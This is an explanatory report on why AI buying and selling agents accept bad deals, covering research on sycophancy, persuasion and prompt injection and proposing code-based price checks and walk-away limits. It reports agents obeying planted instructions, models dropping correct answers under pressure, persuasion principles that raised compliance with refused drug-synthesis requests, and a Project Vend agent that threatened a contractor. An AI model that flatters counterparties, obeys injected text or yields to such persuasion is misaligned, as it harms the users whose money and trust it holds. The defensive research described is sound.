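All five models scored higher as sellers than as buyers, and GPT-5.2 had the widest gap between the two roles. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never proposed a price outside the acceptable range, whereas Llama 3.1 8B did in 10.8% of cases. The small models also often ran out of time, like the deadlocked buyers in the earlier study. Because the scores depend on the secret limits and not on the retail price, they don't measure how often a buyer overpaid.

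The buyers also made poor use of competition. Every model scored lower as a buyer when it faced several sellers than when it faced one, though for some the drop was slight. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 62.9 to 60.3 and Qwen3-14B from 47.4 to 35.7. Having more sellers should help, because a buyer can use one shop's quote to bargain down another's. The tasks may have differed in other ways, but there is no sign that the agents gained from having a choice.

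The price an agent agrees to is a better test of whether it is too eager than how often it reaches a deal. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached a deal at least 98% of the time, but perfectly rational agents would always have done so because both sides stood to gain. In *PrefBench* (2026), which ran 7,500 simulated negotiations over vehicle options, AI sellers sought agreement but bargained weakly for profit. Agents can therefore concede too much when selling as well as when buying.

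### Real belongings, unequal agents

Anthropic's Project Deal experiment tested whether people notice when their agent bargains badly. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then negotiated over Slack to trade the employees' belongings.

In the two runs that mixed Claude Opus 4.5 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gave each person an even chance of getting either model. In the all-Opus run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

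For the same item, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less on average than a Haiku buyer, and an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller. Prices averaged about $20, so Opus saved a buyer roughly 12% of the average price. Agents chose their own trading partners, and Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

The participants hardly noticed. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Averages near the middle could hide unfair deals in both directions, but the participants' preferences also gave little sign that they noticed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. These people could compare the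 results of all four runs, which an ordinary shopper cannot do.

One published exchange shows that a strong model can also be careless with a budget. An employee called Rowan wanted a bike and had asked his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent, which ran on Opus, said in its first post that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for about $75 for the folding bike mentioned earlier, Rowan's offered $55, and they settled on $65. The disclosure probably did little harm, since everyone in the market had received the same $100, but a commercial seller could have made more use of it.

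Asking an agent to bargain hard didn't help either. Buyers who requested aggressive tactics paid 56 cents more on average than other buyers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sellers who requested them did get higher prices, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive, so tougher instructions might matter more against a professional seller.

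## Why agents agree to bad deals

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the agents that paid more than the listed price knew that price from the start. One explanation, the agreement hypothesis, is that developers train language models to please people and finish tasks, so the models agree to deals they should refuse. Under this hypothesis, which is only about behavior, agents act as if a deal had value apart from the user's gain.

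One possible cause is that developers train models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. This can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the person the model is talking to at the expense of accuracy or its task. A sycophantic model might agree with a seller as readily as with a user.

Agents can also be trained or prompted to treat a completed purchase as success. Buecheler and colleagues note that WebShop and VisualWebArena, two established tests of web-shopping agents, measure whether the agent completes its task. They also cite a benchmark of 31,865 real shopping sessions in which models tended to generate more purchases than the shoppers had made. This is only weak evidence, because the models were predicting each shopper's next action and the best was right less than 12% of the time. In their prompt, Zhu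 and colleagues describe the agent as an assistant "helping to purchase a product" but don't include what the product is worth to the user.

A third possibility is that the agent treats the seller's messages like requests from its user. Chat models learn mostly from conversations with someone they should help, so in a negotiation they may try to help the seller too.

These causes would lead to different behaviour if a seller advised against a purchase that was good for the user. An agent that tends to please the seller would drop the purchase, while one that tends to complete purchases would go ahead.

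### A simple model of the hypothesis

The following model is an illustration and does not come from experimental data. Suppose an agent accepts an offer when

V − P + λ ≥ 0 and P ≤ B

V and P are the product's value to the user and its price, as before. B is the budget, and λ (lambda) is the weight the agent gives to closing the deal, in dollars. An agent that cares only about the user's gain has a λ of zero. If the phone is worth $1,100 and λ is $80, the agent accepts any price up to $1,180 within the budget, so it accepts the bad deal at $1,150.

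Real models are less consistent, and the same offer can get different answers in different runs. A common way to allow for this is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(V − P + λ) / s])

Here s sets how random the decisions are. The table uses s = $50 and assumes that the user has no cheaper alternative.

| Price | Good for the user? | Accepted if λ = $0 | Accepted if λ = $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,050 | Yes | 73% | 93% |
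| $1,150 | No | 27% | 65% |

An agent that only makes random mistakes rejects good deals as often as it accepts bad ones. If the agent also favors closing a deal, it rejects fewer good deals and accepts more bad ones. To distinguish random mistakes from a preference for closing, researchers need to count the good deals the agent rejects as well as the bad ones it accepts.

To measure λ, researchers could tell the agent what the phone is worth, make the seller's offer final, and raise the price until the agent accepts only half the time. If that happens at $1,180, λ is $80. The budget must be well above the phone's value, or the agent may refuse only because the price exceeds its budget. In the AgenticPay tests described earlier, the buyer's secret maximum is both the item's value to the buyer and the spending limit, so good behaviour there doesn't show that λ is zero.

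The agent must also know V, the phone's value. An agent that treats a $1,200 budget as the phone's value will accept a price of $1,150 even if λ, the weight it puts on closing a deal, is zero. Zhu and colleagues gave their agents a budget but no value, so we can't tell from their results whether the agents put weight on closing or just mistook the budget for the value.

The weight on closing, λ, can't explain why GPT-4o paid more for headphones with a popularity claim than for a matching pair without one. When an agent chooses between two products, buying either one completes the task, so λ adds the same amount to both and cancels out.

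### How models learn to agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if people favour answers that accept their premises, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. Training on those scores can then make the language model agree with false premises more often.

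*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, and fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers. Preference training, such as RLHF, then teaches it to favour the answers that raters preferred. The table shows how often each model agreed with the user's stated opinions, where 50% would be neutral.

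| Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Across three benchmarks and three models, preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest jump on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from its final training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. The same kind of stage added only 1.5 points to Tülu 3, so these results don't clearly support the idea that rewarding completed tasks makes models agreeable.

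Human approval may still have contributed indirectly. Larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, judging by the models' internal activity.

Sycophancy can spread even when the training data contains nothing sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), pairs of "teacher" models wrote the answers for OLMo 3's preference training. The trained model's sycophancy correlated strongly with the ratio between the two teachers' rates of sycophancy. A developer could therefore pass on sycophancy without any person having rewarded agreement.

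A model can also give in more easily to an objection in conversation than to a claim written beside a question. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They measured how firmly a model held its answer by how much more probable that answer was than the one someone suggested:

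gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push of a suggestion is how much it shrinks this gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap, so a model that rarely switches may simply have started with a large gap.

Even models straight from pre-training gave some weight to a claim in the question, and more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger described as usually wrong. But they mostly kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version gave up correct answers more often than the pre-trained model it came from. The released models dropped more than half of their least firmly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

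Models switched answers even more often when the user named an alternative. When the user wrote "I think the answer is X" after the model had answered, the models with further training switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, they switched on 12% to 52%. The main exception was the released version of Qwen2.5, which usually kept its answer when its confidence was high.

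These results partly conflict with those of the other training study. Yang and colleagues found that even pre-trained models gave in at rates of 59% to 78% on the benchmark where a user challenges an answer. Much of the difference may arise because their challenges grew stronger over four steps, from a simple objection to one with citations, while Yao and colleagues sent a single short message.

If the same pattern holds in shopping, a listing's claim and a seller's objection in a chat would influence an agent for partly different reasons, and a fix for one might not help with the other. But neither study involved purchases, and the main tests used only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are much smaller than the most capable commercial models.

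### A shopkeeper that gave too much away

Anthropic has suspected since the first phase of Project Vend that helpfulness training caused many of the project's problems. It speculated then that this training had made Claude Sonnet 3.7 "far too willing to immediately accede to user requests". Those requests came from customers, while the agent was supposed to protect the shop's money, which fits the idea that agents treat a counterparty's message like a user's request. After the second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, Anthropic wrote that the models had made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

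Anthropic did not test this explanation by running the shop on a model with different training. Some of the agent's behaviour also doesn't fit the explanation. Sonnet 3.7 kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that it was free from the staff fridge next to the shop. When an employee of Andon Labs, which restocked the shop, said that a colleague the agent had mentioned did not exist, the agent threatened to find another restocking service.

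Better prompts later reduced the unwise discounts. The prompts may have weakened the agent's tendency to agree, or given it a clear discount policy for the first time.

### Selling a used car in 2023

An older experiment also used a model as the seller. In *Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023), visitors to a public event in central Europe bargained with GPT-3.5 over a used car. Similar cars cost between $10,000 and $50,000, and the model opened at $45,000. About 60% of the 41 negotiations ended in a deal. The average negotiated price was about $21,700, but roughly 10% of participants got the car for less than $10,000.

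Schneider and colleagues report that the model tended to accept false accusations of error, but their evidence is thin. They say only one participant used the tactic, apparently by accident, and that person was right. The model had called $20,000 the middle of a range from $15,000 to $20,000, and when the buyer objected, it corrected itself and lowered its offer to $17,500. The clearest false accusation came from the researchers, acting as the buyer. When the model treated the $37,000 as the buyer's payment, they replied that it was mistaken and that they would receive the money. It apologised and agreed to give them the money, but not the car.

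Buyers also got lower prices by inventing defects. One buyer complained of rust, and the model cut its price to $10,000. After complaints about winter tyres and torn seats, it cut the price to $9,000. In another conversation, the buyer wrote twice that the car was worth only scrap value without an airbag, and the model offered it for $3,000 and then $2,000.

The set-up made agreement more likely. The prompt instructed GPT-3.5 to negotiate hard but also included the line "Let's agree on a fair price". The instructions and the buyer's messages both came from the user's side of the chat, so agreeing with the buyer also meant agreeing with the user. The prompt didn't describe the car's condition, so the model had no facts it could use to dispute the claim of rust.

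Even so, GPT-3.5 did not give in to every buyer. It usually made small concessions, but it refused one buyer's offers of $19,000 and $20,000 and insisted on $40,000. It also ended a negotiation after a buyer threatened violence. Schneider and colleagues blame reasoning flaws and excessive trust in buyers' claims, and they suggest the model should sometimes have lowered its price to save the sale.

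### Persuasion in 126,000 conversations

The largest experiment on persuading models used requests for help with making regulated drugs, which models should normally refuse, rather than shopping tasks. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared each principle with a matched control prompt that left it out. They ran 126,000 conversations covering six substances, with 500 for each combination of substance, model, principle and prompt type (persuasion or control). The models complied at least partly in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of those that used persuasion.

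| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (the model first grants an easier request) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (the request comes from a family member) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (other people do the same) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority (the request comes from a famous expert) | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is running out) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (the user has done a favour) | 24% | 31% |

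Persuasion increased compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. This happened even though all three models reasoned before answering. Their reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, as in "The user is trying to butter me up".

Praise and favours had the smallest effects, though they might be expected to work best if a wish to please were the main cause. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a ranking, because the results depended heavily on the wording of each prompt. They tentatively suggest that models learn social habits from human text and that training on human feedback then reinforces these habits.

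The results show that ordinary persuasion can move recent models from refusal towards agreement, but not how much extra a shopping agent would pay. The requests also came from the user, and a model should normally give some weight to what its user wants. The results for each principle don't necessarily apply to product listings either. The scarcity prompt warned that a service would soon shut down, whereas low-stock messages in listings often failed to make agents pay more.

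### Agents that refuse to settle

The results from Zhu and colleagues don't fit a general tendency to close deals, which should show up whether models are buying or selling. GPT-4o-mini sometimes overpaid as a buyer, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level and had the highest profit rate of the nine models. The model o3 also closed relatively few deals as a seller, and it got the largest average discount as a buyer.

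The hypothesis that agents give weight to closing a deal fits weaker models better. The three models that most often went over budget as buyers also had the highest rates of selling below cost: Qwen2.5-7B (7.9%), GPT-3.5 (5.8%) and Qwen2.5-14B (2.1%). The lowest rate was 0.3%, for o4-mini. However, a model that is bad at following limits would show the same pattern even if it gave no weight to closing a deal.

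The deadlocks described earlier, in which agents kept bargaining after the seller had stated its lowest price, are compatible with a tendency to complete the purchase. In the model above, a buyer that can't accept because the price is over budget still loses the value of closing if it walks away, so it may keep asking for a discount that will never come. The deadlocks are evidence against a tendency to please the seller, because an agreeable buyer would have given in.

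### Other explanations for bad deals

Weak arithmetic explains some of the errors in the car negotiations. In one, GPT-3.5, acting as the seller, asked for $42,000, met resistance, and then proposed $43,500 as a compromise, which was halfway between two of its own offers. A wish to please the buyer would not explain raising the price. But better arithmetic would not have prevented the deal in another negotiation, where the model first asked for $40,000 and later accepted $2,000 upfront and $100 a month for two years, after correctly adding this up to $4,400.

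Poor instruction-following explains why agents accept deals that exceed a stated budget, since they were clearly told to refuse them. It is a weaker explanation for overpayment within the budget, because GPT-4o-mini had the best record of keeping to budgets but still overpaid when pursuing the vaguer goal of getting the lowest possible price.

An agent can also lose track of earlier information in a long conversation or task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could not process the full history of the Project Vend shop at once, so it had to keep notes. Lost context may be why it dropped its discount codes and then offered them again within days, but it doesn't explain why the agent agreed to the discounts in the first place. It is also a poor explanation for overpayment in the Zhu tests, because sellers there often got the buyer to reveal its budget early in the conversation.

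Sometimes an agent accepts a claim because it has no way to check it. If a buyer says a car is rusty and the agent selling it has no record of its condition, a price cut can be reasonable. A second cut when the buyer repeats the complaint is not, because the agent has learned nothing new. Trust in the other side's claims can't explain why an agent pays $1,150 for a phone listed at $1,000 when the seller has given no reason for the higher price.

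The simplest explanation for that deal is that the agent treated the budget as the phone's value. This would also explain why agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts on the same products, which a fixed λ does not predict.

| Failure | Best-supported explanation | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Paying above the listed price but within the budget (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5) | The agent treats the budget as the product's value | Whether a weight on closing adds to the price |
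| Buying over budget (mostly Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5) | Poor instruction-following | Whether pressure to complete the purchase contributes |
| Cutting a price because of invented defects (GPT-3.5) | Trust in claims it can't check | Why repeating a claim works again |
| Giving discounts to anyone who asks (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Eagerness to please the customer | How much a clear discount policy would have helped |
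| Paying more for a product with a popularity claim (GPT-4o and others) | Trust in the claim, or bias towards its wording | How much the claim is really worth to the user |
| Bargaining until time runs out (mostly Qwen2.5-7B) | Failure to recognise that no deal is possible | Whether the agent avoids ending without a purchase |

The strongest evidence that agents habitually agree comes from Project Vend, where people made direct requests and the agent gave away value for little in return. The evidence from purchases is weaker, because an agent can also make a bad deal by misjudging what a product is worth.

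### An experiment to separate the causes

In a better test, researchers would tell the agent that the phone is worth $1,100 to the user, who can spend up to $1,300. The agent could buy at the seller's final price or leave without a phone. Researchers would vary that price to find the one the agent accepts half the time. They would then repeat the test, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Cause, if the agent stops accepting at a lower price |
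|---|---|
| Show a fixed price with no message from a seller | Agreement with the seller |
| Count a justified refusal as a completed task | Pressure to complete a purchase |
| Make the agent calculate V − P before deciding | Weak arithmetic or failure to compare value and price |
| Remove earlier messages that don't matter to the decision | Overloaded context |
| Remove claims the agent can't check | Trust in the seller's claims |

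Suppose the agent accepts half the time at $1,180 when a seller is talking to it, and at $1,130 when it sees only a fixed price. The seller's messages would account for $50 of the $80, and the researchers would have to use the remaining tests to explain the other $30. To check for poor instruction-following, they could explicitly tell the agent to refuse any price above $1,100. If the agent calculated a loss of $50, repeated the instruction correctly and still bought the phone, that would be strong evidence for the agreement hypothesis.

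The researchers should also run a test in which the seller advises against buying at $1,050, a price at which the user would gain $50. An agent that tends to please the seller would refuse more often, while one that tends to complete purchases would still buy.

With open models, researchers could also change the model itself. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identified a small set of attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, through which a user's stated opinion influences the model's answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. If disabling the same heads in a bargaining agent reduced overpayment without worsening its arithmetic, sycophancy would be a likely cause. If overpayment stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because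 a seller's offer may influence the model through different components than a user's opinion does.

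## Checking the price and the offer before the agent commits

If an agent agrees to pay $1,150 for a phone listed at $1,000, for whatever reason, software can still stop the purchase before the order is placed. By then the offer consists of a few facts and a price, and ordinary code can compare that price with a limit, such as $1,008. The seller's arguments for the higher price can't affect this check because the code compares only the two numbers.

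*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) tested how well a separate check protects shopping agents from altered product photos. The alterations were invisible to people but designed to make an agent told to buy the cheapest item pick an expensive one. Across 200 simulated scenarios, they worked 82% of the time against Mobile-Agent-v2, an agent program running on the older Qwen-VL-Chat model. Two methods of making the image-reading part of the model more robust reduced the success rate to 58% and 53%, while a "Verify-then-Act" check before the agent could act reduced it to 12%.

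The check lowered the agent's accuracy on unaltered pages from 96% to 88%. Qian and Kang recommend using something other than a neural network to verify limits such as price. They also warn that an attacker could target the software that reads the price from the screen.

### A price check step by step

A price check needs a reference price that the seller can't set. It could work like this:

1. Identify the exact item by its barcode or part number, along with anything else that affects its price, such as condition, storage and network lock.
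2. Collect current prices for that item from sources the seller doesn't control, counting each company once.
3. Add compulsory delivery, taxes and fees to every price, including the offer.
4. Take the median of the collected totals as the reference price, R.
5. Choose a tolerance, t, and calculate the ceiling: C = R × (1 + t).
6. Choose a larger margin, d, for suspiciously low prices and calculate the floor: L = R × (1 − d).
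7. Pass an offer between L and C. Reject anything above C or refer it to the user, and investigate anything below L. If there are too few prices to compare, report that there is no reference price.

Suppose five shops charge $940, $950, $960, $980 and $995 for the phone, including delivery. The median is $960. A tolerance of 5% above the median gives a ceiling of $1,008, and 25% below it gives a floor of $720.

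| Offer | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right phone, unknown shop | $640 | Investigate the seller |
| Phone locked to another network | $960 | Reject as the wrong item |
| Right phone at the listed price | $1,000 | Pass |
| Right phone, price raised a little | $1,050 | Reject or refer to the user |
| Right phone, price raised further | $1,150 | Reject or refer to the user |

This comparison doesn't use the user's $1,200 budget. An unusual price also distorts the median less than the average. If the highest price changed from $995 to $3,000, the average would rise from $965 to $1,366, but the median would stay at $960.

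The price floor matters because fake shops, like the one with the half-price swimsuit, attract buyers with low prices and would pass any check that rejects only high ones.

Models differ in how well they detect this danger. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) gave 16 models a series of clothing and hotel purchases and changed the details one or two at a time. Some models always refused a deep, unexplained discount from a new, unrated seller, while others began to buy as the user's instructions became looser. When an unrated seller charged a normal price, Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought, but the most permissive models bought at least 93% of the time.

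A low price can be genuine, so the check should examine the seller before rejecting the offer. It could look up the shop's company registration, the age of its web address and its ratings from an outside source. A clearance sale at an established shop would then pass.

### Evidence from partial checks

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure in a shopping agent, but two 2026 studies tested parts of it.

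*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes checks built for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system of signed purchase records. The checking software records each product's identifier and price when the agent displays it. It accepts the final cart only if every line matches that record, the quantity is no more than the user requested, and the total equals the sum of the lines. Combined with checks on who receives the money and on reused records, the software caught all seven types of altered cart, including inflated prices and unrequested extras, and rejected no honest carts.

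The same checks can't detect a seller who persuades the agent to choose a more expensive product at its displayed price. Louck and colleagues tested this with false claims, such as that the more expensive product had replaced a discontinued cheaper one. The tactic worked 73.3% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 41.1% on GPT-5.5 and 1.2% on Claude Opus 5. The researchers ran 68 of the resulting carts through their checks, and all passed. These carts fit the warning of a payment-dispute company executive in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* that a manipulated purchase could still appear fully authorised.

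Louck and colleagues added a rule that requires the user's confirmation when the cart contains a product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets the request. The rule was certain to flag all 68 carts, and did, because every promoted product cost more. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product in which the user had stated no budget.

When the user does state a budget, the rule treats it as permission to spend, and the agent doesn't ask the user to confirm. With a $1,200 budget, the rule would allow the $1,150 phone. Checking against an outside reference price would stop that deal, but the payment protocol's records don't show whether the original price was fair.

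The other study, *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), shows how hard it is to choose a price tolerance. Its simulated agents buy small online services, with prices and failure rates modelled on real payment data. Dishonest sellers overcharge by 15% to 70%, but 14.6% of honest purchases also cost over 15% more than the quoted price. When the researchers tuned their detectors to send at most 10% of honest purchases for review, the price tolerance came out at 45%, and the detectors caught only 3% of the overcharges. To catch more, they would have had to refuse about a fifth of honest purchases.

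These detectors had no outside reference price. Srivastava and Paul, who work for the company Gordon AI, call outside information about sellers the largest unused signal. A seller can gradually raise the price an agent normally pays, but it could shift an outside reference price only by raising its advertised price for everyone. The researchers leave adding such a reference to future work.

A 5% tolerance works for the phone because all five shops' prices fall below the ceiling. But it would block many legitimate air fares, which can change by more than 5% in a day. Tolerances therefore need to vary by product, ideally according to how much legitimate prices differ.

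### Where a price check fails

A price check is reliable only if it compares the same product. If it compares the phone with a version that has twice the storage, an inflated price can look like a bargain. Agents still make many such mistakes. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), open-weight models built exactly the right cart in only 30% to 57% of cases. Filling a cart is harder than matching one phone, but the result is a reason to make the check stop when it can't confirm an important detail.

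Bundles make matching even harder. A seller might offer the phone with a case for $1,150 as one product that no other shop sells. The check can price the parts separately. Adding $960 for the phone and, say, $25 for the case gives a reference price of $985 and a ceiling of $1,034. This doesn't work when the extra is an "exclusive" warranty with no market price. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that their spending rule can also miss an accessory bundled into a single listing, and suggest that marketplaces restrict such listings.

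A dishonest seller could also corrupt the comparison by filling a price-comparison site with fake shops. Suppose the seller adds fake offers of $1,200 to the five honest ones for the phone. Four fake offers raise the median to $995 and the ceiling to about $1,045, so the check still stops the $1,150 deal. A fifth raises the median to $1,097.50 and the ceiling to about $1,152, so the deal passes. Counting companies instead of web pages and drawing prices from several unconnected sources both make this attack more expensive.

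Some goods have no reference price. For example, nobody else was selling the folding bike in Anthropic's office market or the speaking slot in Davos. A seller can also give an ordinary product its own model number so that nothing appears comparable. In these cases, missing price data shouldn't count as passing the check. The user has to supply a limit, or the agent has to ask the user before buying.

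Fair prices also change. If every shop raised its price by 8% this morning, yesterday's quotes would make the check reject a fair offer of about $1,037. Old quotes are more dangerous after a price cut, when they let the agent overpay. The software should record when it collected each price and fetch new ones before it makes a final decision.

A price check also can't show whether a more expensive product is worth the extra money. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that buyers' agents pay a fraction of a cent for verified facts about a product. Such a service could expose an invented award if someone other than the seller verified the facts.

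### Comparing offers outside the conversation

To counter first-proposal bias, the habit of taking the first offer, the software can hold every offer until, say, three have arrived or ten minutes have passed. Code then removes the offers that don't meet the user's requirements and sorts the rest by total price. If a fast seller asks $1,050 and slower ones ask $990 and $960, the fast seller no longer gets the sale just for replying first.

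No published test appears to show how much a waiting rule would save. Giving the model more sellers to choose from may not be enough, since buyers in the AgenticPay tests scored no better with several sellers than with one. This is a reason to have code rank the offers.

Code needs offers in a standard form to rank them. A shopping agent could convert each seller's messages into fields for the item, condition, quantity, total price, delivery date, return terms and expiry time. Praise, invented deadlines and planted instructions have no field, so they don't reach the ranking step.

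Structured offers don't protect an agent that also reads the sales talk. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, sellers sent formal proposals separately from the chat, yet some agents still fell for planted instructions. Putting a popularity claim in a structured format can even strengthen it, as it did for the Jev model in the headphone tests. Structured offers should therefore omit such claims unless another source confirms them.

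In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), negotiating models receive the latest structured offer alongside the full conversation. They don't have to work out the current terms from the chat, but they still read everything the other side writes. The experiment uses this format to run its negotiations, not as a defence.

Converting a seller's message into a structured offer requires a model or other software that can interpret ordinary language, and the seller may be able to confuse it. A message could offer the phone for "$960 today" and mention a $90 activation fee three paragraphs later. The code should therefore check the structured offer against the total on the checkout page before it submits the order.

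Another approach is to warn the agent about the trick. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested warnings about hidden costs and items that a shop adds to the basket without being asked. It assumed a perfect detector, so the agent always got the right warning. The results therefore don't show how well warnings would work in a real shop, where the detector would sometimes miss the trick.

### Fixing a walk-away price before talks begin

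In a negotiation, a seller can use the user's budget as an anchor. A walk-away price, fixed before the first message, gives the agent a limit that doesn't depend on what the seller says. If the software knows what the phone is worth to the user (V), the ceiling from the price check (C) and the budget (B), the walk-away price is the lowest of the three:

W = min(V, C, B)

For the phone, the limit is the lowest of $1,100, $1,008 and $1,200, so the agent should leave if the seller won't go below $1,008. When V is unknown, C and B still set a limit. The user's own valuation matters much more for a unique item with no C.

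The negotiating model doesn't need the $1,200 budget. The software can give it only the $1,008 limit or the next offer to make. The model then can't reveal the budget or treat it as the phone's value. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, which suggests that hiding the budget would help, but they didn't test this.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026) puts a walk-away price in the buyer's instructions. The model must never accept a higher price, reveal its limit or lower an offer it has already made. These rules are sensible, but a model can break rules in its prompt, so it is safer to have a program block any acceptance above the limit, such as $1,008.

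Newer models stay within a clear price limit when the decision is simple. Across the 16 models tested by Shimizu and colleagues, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, agents bought an otherwise suitable product priced 20% above the user's stated limit only 0.4% of the time. Below the limit, price hardly mattered. Under neutral or permissive instructions, the models bought 91% to 99% of the time whether the price was 12% or 90% of the limit.

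Spending most of a limit isn't necessarily a mistake, but the result shows how much the limit affects what a model will spend. A $1,008 limit would stop the $1,150 purchase, while a $1,200 limit probably wouldn't. The models made single decisions with no seller arguing back, so the result doesn't show how well they would keep to a limit after 20 rounds of pressure.

### Letting rules set the price

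Software can go further and take every pricing decision away from the model. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed such a system for freight brokers, who buy transport from haulage companies. A formula sets each offer, and a language model, if there is one, only puts it into words. In its basic form, the offer in round k of T is

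offer(k) = m + (k/T)^(1/β) × (r − m)

Here m is the opening offer and r is the target price. The buyer holds firm until late if β is below 1 and concedes early if it is above 1. Nguyen and colleagues set β to 3 divided by the percentage gap between m and r, so the buyer holds out longer when there is more to gain.

Suppose the agent opens at $900 for the phone, aims for $960 and has ten rounds. The gap is 6.7%, so β is 0.45. The agent offers about $913 in round five, $937 in round eight and $960 in round ten. The formula stays the same even if the seller tells a sad story or makes a threat. The agent accepts a seller's price only if it is no higher than the agent's own next offer.

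The researchers compared the formula with GPT-OSS 20B, a model that set its own prices, in simulated deals with the same scripted hauliers. The savings rate is the share the broker kept of the gap between the highest and lowest acceptable prices, counting only completed deals.

| Broker | Deals reached | Savings rate |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 64.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.6% | 64.2% |

The formula's higher savings rate overstates its advantage, because the model closed more deals with stubborn hauliers, and those deals tend to save less. If a failed negotiation counts as zero savings, the two brokers' rates are almost equal, at about 44% and 45%. The formula's clearest advantage was consistency. It never lowered an offer it had made, whereas the model did so 2.6 times per negotiation on average.

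Sellers can also take advantage of a predictable buyer by holding out. In the larger set of tests, the formula's savings rate was 81.3% against cooperative hauliers but 66.6% against those that conceded only late in the talks. A seller who knew the phone agent's formula could wait for the $960 offer in round ten. The user would still pay a fair price but would lose the chance of a better one.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the design resists prompt injection because the pricing formula never reads the other side's messages, but they didn't test this with an attack. The system still has to extract the price from the seller's message, and an attacker could target that step. When the researchers tested the formula against AI hauliers, they used templates to word its offers, so that experiment didn't test having a model word them.

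### Asking a second model

Code can compare prices, but it can't easily tell whether a vaguely described shoe meets a request for a comfortable one. A second model can review that kind of judgement before the agent places the order. It might catch a wrong product, an instruction planted in a listing or a purchase based on weak evidence.

Shimizu and colleagues had a small model from the GPT-5 mini class check only whether the product information settles the user's stated concern. If it doesn't, the system asks the user to confirm. Applied to the recorded decisions of all 16 shopping models, this check caught every purchase in which the information was missing or contradictory, compared with 60% for a check that relied on each shopping model's own assessment of the evidence. The small model's check interrupted 2% of purchases that had good evidence.

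The test was easier than a real shop because the researchers controlled whether the information was complete, missing or contradictory, and none of it was a lie. A seller who falsely wrote that a narrow shoe had a wide toe would supply the evidence the reviewer checked for. The reviewer also didn't judge the price.

Giving a reviewer a broader task may produce more false alarms. Srivastava and Paul asked a language model to check agents' written reasoning for four problems, including obedience to planted instructions and plans to evade a spending rule. The model caught 26% of the cases on average and wrongly flagged 13.3% of honest ones. In the same test, a simple list of suspicious patterns caught 20% with no false alarms, though the researchers had written both the patterns and the honest examples.

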